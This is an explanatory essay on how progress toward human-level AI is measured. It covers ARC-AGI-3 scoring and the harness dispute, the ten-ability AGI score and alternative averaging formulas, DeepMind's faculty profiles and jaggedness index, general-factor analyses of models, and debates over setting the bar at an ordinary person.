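An AI's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, and an AI matches the human baseline on the first three, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

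ARC Prize made this scoring more lenient soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize then replaced it with a median, which is easier to match, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.50% instead of 0.25% in the revised report of April 2026. No leading model reached 1% at launch under either baseline.

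The scores then rose quickly. Alberto's newsletter issue *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He remarked that if the trend continued, AI systems would saturate the test by the end of the year. In July Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and Astra overtook it in September.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
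| Human check | At least one of three high-IQ testers solved each puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020 competition) | Single digits | 0.5% |
| Later AI score | 97.5% (Opus 5, July 2026) | 90.4% (Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (Astra, September 2026) |

### The dispute over the harness

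Astra has two scores because ARC Prize changed its mind about what to test. At launch, ARC Prize refused to use any harness for official results, arguing that a future AGI would not need help designed for the task at hand. It also had evidence that such help could make scores misleading. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a Duke University harness whose builders had worked with a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The builders' knowledge of some games had raised the score, and that knowledge did not carry over to the other game.

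However, the official set-up also removed ordinary features that had nothing to do with ARC. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, the company described two of them. One preserves a model's reasoning from one request to the next, where the official harness discarded it after every move. The other, compaction, summarises old parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 38.3% with both settings, against the official 7.8%. (That is nearly a fivefold increase and OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.)

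Chollet largely conceded the point. He told critics that testers could fairly use general settings available to every customer, as long as they reported them and the cost, but still could not use harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize ran it with both the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and the Provider Adapter, which uses both of the features OpenAI had described. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

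| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. A model in that setting should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of the game so far. Astra's performance in the Standard harness seems to have been limited more by memory than by reasoning ability.

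TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump. The adapter's score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on, and nobody put knowledge of the games into it, whereas the Duke team could have put such knowledge into theirs.

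Astra learned the games faster than people did, by ARC Prize's measure. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

Astra's advantage is in experience, but it cost more than the human players. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet suggested in 2019 that one might also count computation and energy, and people would do better on a measure that did.

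### Why a perfect score does not settle the question

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Yet it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games are much tidier than the real world. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

This can look like moving the goalposts. Critics had long accused sceptics of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine could do it. Chollet replied in 2019 that no single skill had ever been good evidence of intelligence in a machine, since engineers can always build for a known task. That reply is weaker for ARC, because he designed it to resist that kind of preparation. Still, ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not prove AGI. Chollet had also warned in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict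 success at anything else, and he accepted that his hopes for the test might fail, as Newell's hopes for chess had.

A more worrying possibility is that the newest models were trained on similar games. Companies that trained models after March 2026 knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 and could have prepared their models for such games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder reports a hint of this for Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

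The same doubt applies to Astra. As in the second half of the worked example, ten quick tries look the same whether a system is a brilliant learner or has played a thousand similar games before. Independent researchers have trouble checking which is true because they generally cannot get the private games. *Schema* (2026), for instance, tests its agent on the 25 public games, which ARC Prize rejects as a measure of progress towards AGI.

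In October 2026, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two results and noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval score for Astra. OpenAI had thus published strong evidence that its model can learn unfamiliar games, but no result from GDPval, its own test of the paid work that its Charter makes the standard for AGI.

### Learning that lasts

An ARC game takes minutes, and a player needs nothing from one game to start the next, whereas a person's first month in a job makes the second month easier. Chollet's formula makes a similar simplification by treating a system as starting each task with only its built-in priors, although he notes that one could extend it to learning over a lifetime.

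The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is what AI systems mainly lack. In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argues that people are valuable at work mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A language model doesn't carry what it learned in one session into the next. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after her first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method that would never produce a good player, however good the notes became.

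Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made a related argument on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He said that if AGI means a system that can do every job from the start, then a human being is not an AGI. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they keep learning. He imagines a system like a very bright and eager 15-year-old, who knows little but could become a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would do much of its learning after it started work.

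The usual reply is that a system can learn on the job without any change to the underlying model. It can keep a very long context (the text it considers at one time), or write to an external memory and consult it later, much as a new employee uses a notebook. The ARC results support this to some extent. At the same high reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 99.9% when it could retain more of its own history. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact algebraic shorthand for its notes, which recorded where objects were and which moves had to follow. In another harness, which let it run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find its way, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

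Patel had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that models become more useful during a session, and that a running summary might preserve some of what they learn. But he expected summaries to work poorly outside software engineering, a field where much of the work is already text. The ARC games don't test that prediction, since successful human attempts took a median of about eight minutes and the rules were simple enough to write down. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. For work like that, good notes may be enough. The saxophone is a harder case, because a student can understand what she did wrong and still need months of practice to correct it.

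## How can a system's distance from human level be scored?

A model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person but remember nothing of it the next day. To score how far such a system is from human level, we need a way to weigh what it does well against what it can't do at all. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult", and they score systems on a scale where 100% means AGI.

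A score of 100% represents a "well-educated" person, which here means someone highly proficient at everything on the test, from calculus to keeping a musical beat. That is a stricter standard than having a college degree.

### Ten abilities and one total

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Researchers built the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who did well on one vocabulary test also tended to do well on another, they grouped both under a broader ability. The resulting hierarchy has the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow this scheme.

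Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from it and gave each one 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
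| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
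| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides further. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes induction (finding the rule behind some examples), worth 4%; deduction and understanding what other people know, worth 2% each; and planning and adaptation, worth 1% each. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker must infer the unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost three points, the one for adaptation and two of the four for induction.

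Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam. They sometimes name an existing dataset, but they usually treat a good result on it as necessary but not sufficient, because a dataset covers only part of a task. A grader can use the best tests available at the time and mark the answers by hand, which makes the score harder to outgrow than an ordinary benchmark. But two graders might give the same model different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable. The 57% is therefore an informed estimate without an error bar, and we shouldn't read much into a difference of two or three points.

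*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses several families of AGI definition. It credits this definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling only in the few areas that suit it. But it notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. It is therefore unclear whether an assistant that answers every question correctly but starts nothing by itself would qualify.

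Scores for newer models would be very useful but are hard to find. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which uses the ten abilities in a mathematical model, still takes its figures from the original paper. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues called a score of 100% unlikely within a year. That year is almost over, and there is no published score for Astra or Opus 5 to compare with the forecast. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed, but its first piece of evidence is ARC-AGI-3, which covers only a small part of the table above.

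### What an average hides

GPT-5's total is the arithmetic mean of its ten ability scores. As percentages of each ability's maximum, those scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. The zero for long-term memory storage lowers the total by ten points, as much as losing ten percentage points in every ability would.

That seems wrong, since a person who could store no new memories would need constant care. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

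*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a different total, the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness in one limits the whole. GPT-5 gets 0% on this measure because one zero score is enough to make the total zero.

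Going from 57% to 0% because of a choice of formula is rather drastic, so Fourati uses a whole family of means, controlled by an exponent *p*:

AGI*ₚ* = (average of score*ᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With *p* = 0.5, we take the square root of each score, average the roots and square the result. GPT-5's roots average about 0.70, which gives 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

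| Exponent *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati takes GPT-5's total to be 58%, not 57%, so his figures for it are slightly high. The true geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is zero, but he reports 16% because he replaces each zero with 10⁻⁶ so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. If he had used a number a thousand times smaller, the result would have been about 8%.

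The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0% to 1%, hardly anyone would notice, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 39%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 57.1%. The published scores are too coarse for such a sensitive formula. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten for each ability, and they describe storage as "near 0%" in their discussion, so the result depends on whether storage is scored as exactly zero or slightly above it.

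Fourati supports his numbers by comparing them with scores on two other tests. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% is to its score on ARC-AGI-2, which was about 10% or 18% depending on the version. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it got on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things and two near-matches could easily be luck. Opus 5's much higher score on ARC-AGI-2 didn't show that its abilities had become balanced.

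Fourati also applied the measure to 17 public benchmarks for four models released in 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Models with similar averages received different scores once he penalised uneven performance, which is useful to anyone choosing between them. He notes, however, that no formula can penalise a weakness that the benchmarks don't test.

Each of the ten scores is itself an average, and Fourati notes that the stricter means would reduce GPT-5's 70% for reasoning to 19% or even 5%. He concludes that 24% is still too generous. But the same rule cuts GPT-4's general knowledge from 80% to 6%, only because it scored zero for culture, which includes recognising famous people in pictures. A deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A formula that treats all ten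 abilities alike doesn't distinguish crippling weaknesses from less serious ones.

The dispute matters little for deciding whether a system is AGI. Each ability can earn at most 10%, however superhuman the performance, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks on every ability, and then all these means equal 100%. The choice of mean affects only how far away a system appears to be before it reaches 100%, but that distance is usually what people want to know.

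### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has no total to argue about. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
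- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Unlike the CHC abilities, the faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list are based on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as test scores. The list has no separate categories for reading and mathematics, which are each worth a tenth of the AGI score and together gave GPT-5 20 of its 57 points. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to report it. Learning and metacognition are each separate faculties. A language model would probably look less impressive on this list than on the CHC one, even with the same test questions.

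Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, in several formats, and keep the tasks private so that nobody can train on them. An independent party audits both the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tool access. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This is a more ordinary comparison group than the highly proficient adults used for the AGI score. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty and report the ten percentages side by side, each with its uncertainty.

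Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the people in the sample, though few people would be above the median on all ten. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no sample captures the full range of what people can do.

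Percentiles compare a system with people explicitly, whereas the AGI score does so only through the grader's idea of an educated adult. However, percentiles can exaggerate small gaps. If almost everyone scores between 98% and 100% on an easy object-recognition test, a system that scores 97% lands at the bottom of the human range, next to one that scores 20%. For some purposes that low ranking is correct, since an error rate higher than any ordinary person's can be dangerous when driving a car. But the percentile profile alone doesn't show which system is close to human level, so testers should publish the raw scores too.

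The framework was still a plan when it came out, and its three sample profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues judged that existing benchmarks were not good enough to profile a real system, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They wrote that they were developing private tests with academic researchers. Until someone runs those tests on a model and on a proper human sample, only the earlier, rougher AGI score is available of the two.

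### How uneven is the profile?

A profile can be low and level or high and spiky, and for someone deciding whether to trust a system, the spikes may matter as much as the height. In January 2026 another group at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure them. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by converting each score into a distance from the human average (this Altman is Dan, not OpenAI's Sam):

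z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, so a z of 1 means that the model beats the average by that much. Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, because a few results far above human level would otherwise outweigh all the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own capped z-scores. It is 0 if those scores are all the same, whether above or below the human average.

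They illustrate the method with two tests, the AIME (a mathematics competition for strong American school students) and ARC-AGI-1.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
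| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests, and it is smoother because it improved more on the test where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker. Morris and colleagues present this comparison as an illustration, not as a finding about Gemini, and two tests could hardly support a finding. The index for two tests is half the distance between their z-scores.

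The scores also depend heavily on which humans are used for comparison. People who sit the AIME have already done well in an earlier competition, whereas the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from a broader group. Most adults would get almost nothing right on the AIME. Measured against them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would hit the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its jaggedness would rise from 1.5 to about 2 without any change to the model. The cap also means that a future model 4 standard deviations above people on one test and 40 above on another would count as perfectly smooth, because both scores would be cut to 3.

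So the index is most useful for comparing successive models on the same tests, against the same group of people. Morris and colleagues also suggest tracking the lowest score in a system's profile. Carrying out a complex plan, including a dangerous one, takes several abilities together, so they suspect that a rise in the lowest score is an early sign of risk that a very high score on one ability would not give. They also expect systems with very uneven abilities to work alongside people, and systems with similar scores across abilities to replace them, perhaps quite suddenly once they are cheap enough. They had no data to test either idea.

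### Do a machine's abilities rise together?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tries to check whether AI models' scores rise and fall together, as people's do. The paper treats models like people taking an intelligence test and benchmarks like the questions.

He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies don't report every benchmark for every model, so only 42% of the possible scores were available. His main analysis therefore uses five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science, and the 19 models that have scores on all five. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the five scores that captures the most variation between models.

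That one average captured 90% of the differences, compared with usually 40–60% in people. On the face of it, language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

Much of this correlation, however, comes from differences in release date. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2023 at almost everything because engineers improved everything in between, so scores on different benchmarks will rise together in any sample that mixes the two. Testing infants along with adults would produce a very large "general factor" for the same reason. Krakauer corrected for this in two ways, by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time and by comparing only models released within months of each other.

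| Models compared | Number of models | Differences captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| All, raw scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every company improved its models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so models differed mainly in how far this had been taken. Then companies began to specialise in coding, long chains of reasoning and tool use, and the common factor weakened. For models released after September 2024 it falls to 64%, and there are hints of a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall.

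The general factor is well supported. It is statistically significant in every group large enough to test, and an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found one that captured 66% of the differences. The evidence for the fall is much weaker. Seven models are very few for estimating such a percentage, and the 64% rests on four models and four benchmarks, too few to test. A separate test found a significant break in early 2024, but Krakauer warns that it can mistake gradual change over time for a change in structure. He also says the second factor is unconfirmed.

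Krakauer also reports that after he removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he takes this to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But his method makes this result nearly inevitable. All five benchmarks count about equally in the common factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. The five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer found −0.24. The remainders also form pairs, with competition mathematics alongside graduate science and school arithmetic alongside programming. This is more interesting because it suggests some real specialisation, if 19 models are enough to show it.

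A general factor is of limited use for scoring a system's distance from human level. It means that a model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at science too, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with a person. None of the five benchmarks tests long-term memory, so a model could score zero on it even when the general factor is strong.

### What a human test measures in a machine

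Factor analysis can find an ability only where people differ. Almost every adult can recognise their own kitchen or remember that they are in the middle of a conversation, so tests of these abilities would show hardly any differences and contribute little to a theory built on such differences. Yet a machine may fail at these very tasks. The AGI score partly avoids the problem by adding tasks that no IQ test would include, such as recalling what the user talked about yesterday, but its designers had to think of those tasks themselves because the theory didn't supply them.

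The reverse problem is that abilities that occur together in people can occur separately in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing and zero for recognising letters within words, a profile no human writer has. A person who writes a good essay can almost certainly spell "door", so examiners can test a few of a person's skills and infer the rest. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that comparing scores across families of models requires evidence that the test items measure the same thing in each family. Finding a common factor shows that scores are correlated in a sample, but it doesn't show that a single mechanism inside the models causes the correlation.

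Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a measure has to start with humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that CHC theory is the best-tested account of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human thinking probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities missing from the list, as some already have with laser-based vision. They call their taxonomy a starting point. Both replies seem fair for a standard called "human-level". Human abilities are the right list for testing whether a system can do what people can, even if they describe the machine's internal workings badly, but they are a poor guide to what else it might do.

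A system's score depends on how its abilities are divided into categories. An influential list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They include smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. McGrew's list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI score treats them as two, and either choice is reasonable. If we merge the two, GPT-5 gets 20% for long-term memory as a whole. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine abilities rises from 57% to 61%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

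Weights raise the same difficulty. If long-term storage counted for 28% of the total and the other nine abilities for 8% each, GPT-5 would score 46%. If storage didn't count, it would score 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. That is true, but it means a headline such as "57% of the way to AGI" partly reflects their preferences.

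It is harder to agree on whether a system should get credit for what it does with tools. Hendrycks and colleagues object to what they call "capability contortions", where a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability. A model may keep a whole project in its context because it can't form lasting memories, or search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. They argue that this is inefficient and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They may well be right, but then tasks lasting weeks would reveal the problem. An assistant that consults its notes and correctly tells you the address you gave it this morning has completed the task. Denying it the point would mean requiring it to remember as people do, which would make the standard partly human-like as well as human-level.

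Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, built-in tools included, partly because companies often don't disclose where the model ends and the rest begins. They acknowledge that a memory test means little if the system can look up the answer online, and that better software would raise a model's measured intelligence even if the model itself hadn't changed. To partly address this, they would give the human sample the same tools. Krakauer goes further and compares testing a modern model without tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write. He is surely right when a company will deploy the whole system, but including the tools makes it harder for a researcher to work out why the model fails.

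Leakage is another problem, because anyone can read the example questions in *A Definition of AGI*, including the people who assemble training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or use similar but different ones, and graders can keep doing so because the score doesn't depend on a fixed dataset. New questions expose a model that has memorised answers, but they are less likely to expose one that has practised thousands of card-sorting tests. The same problem makes the ARC results harder to interpret.

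Burnell and colleagues' private tests are better protected, but outsiders can't inspect them, and a company that builds AI models is helping to write them. Independent auditors would ease that worry, but they would have to keep the questions private after sending them to a model running on its developer's computers.

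## Why set the bar at an ordinary human, and what speaks against it?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, while other definitions use experts or the best human at each task.

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, accepts Byrnes's account of AGI but argues for setting the bar at an ordinary person instead of the level he requires. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that most of them would fail must be measuring something else.

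When the bar for AGI is set too high, the cause is often a modest-sounding phrase such as "anything a human can do on a computer". One human can write a compiler, another can compose a film score, and another can find the error in a long proof. A machine that can do whatever *any* human can do has to match all of them, which no person has ever done. The post calls this an accidental sleight of hand. People present AGI as a human-level milestone, then say it is very far away because machines fall short of a standard that almost no human meets.

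The post proposes several milestones instead of one.

| Term | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person, though it may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |
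| Weak ASI | Match the best humans |
| Strong ASI | Far exceed the best humans |

Its author thought that baby AGI already existed and was at most two years old, and that weak AGI was almost here. Naming these steps lets people see how fast AI is moving. If the only named milestone is a distant one, every earlier system is labeled "not AGI", however much better it is than the last. This is a good reason to have several terms, but it doesn't show which step should be called AGI.

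There is some evidence that the bar has moved. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago. He also thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. A commenter under the LessWrong post explains that people used to expect a system with such a broad range of abilities to have the remaining ones too. Instead they got models that could analyse differential equations better than most maths graduates but couldn't cite a reference correctly. (The post's author replied that the citation problem had since become less serious.) On this account, the bar moved partly because people learned that their old tests were worse than they had thought.

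### Has an ordinary-human bar already been passed?

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they begin by arguing that general intelligence does not have to be perfect, because people make mistakes even in their own specialities, or universal, because nobody can do every cognitive task. They also say it does not have to work as human minds do, or exceed them. Chen thinks people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

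They then sort the evidence into three tiers, much as we might when judging a stranger. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that leading models reach the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because few humans reach it.

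They answer two familiar objections by pointing to similar limits in humans. Language models sometimes invent facts, but people have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. However, Hawking lost the use of his body as an adult, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, not that it can develop without movement.

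These replies defend language models against demands that individual people fail, but not against demands that nearly everyone meets, such as remembering this morning's conversation in the afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, which is a failure even by the standard of an ordinary human. Chen and his colleagues could answer that some people with severe amnesia still reason normally, and we don't deny them general intelligence. That seems right, but we also wouldn't expect such people to hold most jobs without a lot of help.

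"Has general intelligence" and "is AGI" may be different claims. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from one term to the other. Their argument is fairly strong if AGI only means general intelligence in a machine, but they need to show much more if it means a machine that could take over what an ordinary person does, as Gubrud had in mind in 1997.

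### How many people would pass?

Even the LessWrong post's strong AGI is harder to reach than it sounds, because a person who is average overall is not average at everything. The figures below show how much this difference matters, but they come from simple assumptions, not a survey.

The AGI score covers ten abilities, and half of all people are at or above the median on each one. If the abilities were independent, so that people with good memories were no more likely than others to be good at mathematics, (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be at or above the median on all ten.

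Human abilities are not independent, though. Suppose instead that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. Then the answer is 1 in 11, for a reason that takes only a few steps:

1. To produce such scores, draw one random number for a person's general talent and one more for each of the ten abilities, all from the same bell curve centred on zero. Her score on an ability is the general number plus that ability's own number.
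2. She is above the median on an ability if the sum is positive, which means that the ability's own number is larger than minus the general number.
3. She is above the median on all ten if minus the general number is the smallest of the eleven.
4. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so changing the sign of the general number makes no difference to the odds. Each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest.

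A correlation of 0.5 is reasonably realistic, because it implies that one common factor accounts for 55% of the differences between people, which is within the usual range of 40–60% that Krakauer gives.

| Abilities at or above the median | Share of people, if independent | Share of people, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| At least nine | 1% | 18% |
| At least eight | 5% | 27% |
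| At least five | 62% | 55% |

A bar of "median on everything" therefore excludes about ten people out of eleven, even under the more generous assumption that abilities are correlated. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. They may be right, but most people have one too. If the bar were the top tenth on every ability, about 1 person in 600 would pass with correlated abilities. With independent ones, it would be 1 in 10 billion, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive.

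A bar that ordinary people pass has to allow for their weakest ability. Given the correlations between the ten abilities, a typical person's weakest is at about the 14th percentile, so a definition that required at least that level on all ten would include about half of humanity. It would still exclude GPT-5, which can't form lasting memories and so falls far below the 14th percentile on that ability.

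### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss testing for this by training an AI system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis says that for now "the answer is clearly no". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed the same test with a cutoff of 1911, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

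Chen and his colleagues consider this tier of evidence superhuman. This difference in standards is largely why they and Hassabis reach different verdicts. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI in January 2026. Within weeks, the *Nature* article declared that AGI had arrived.

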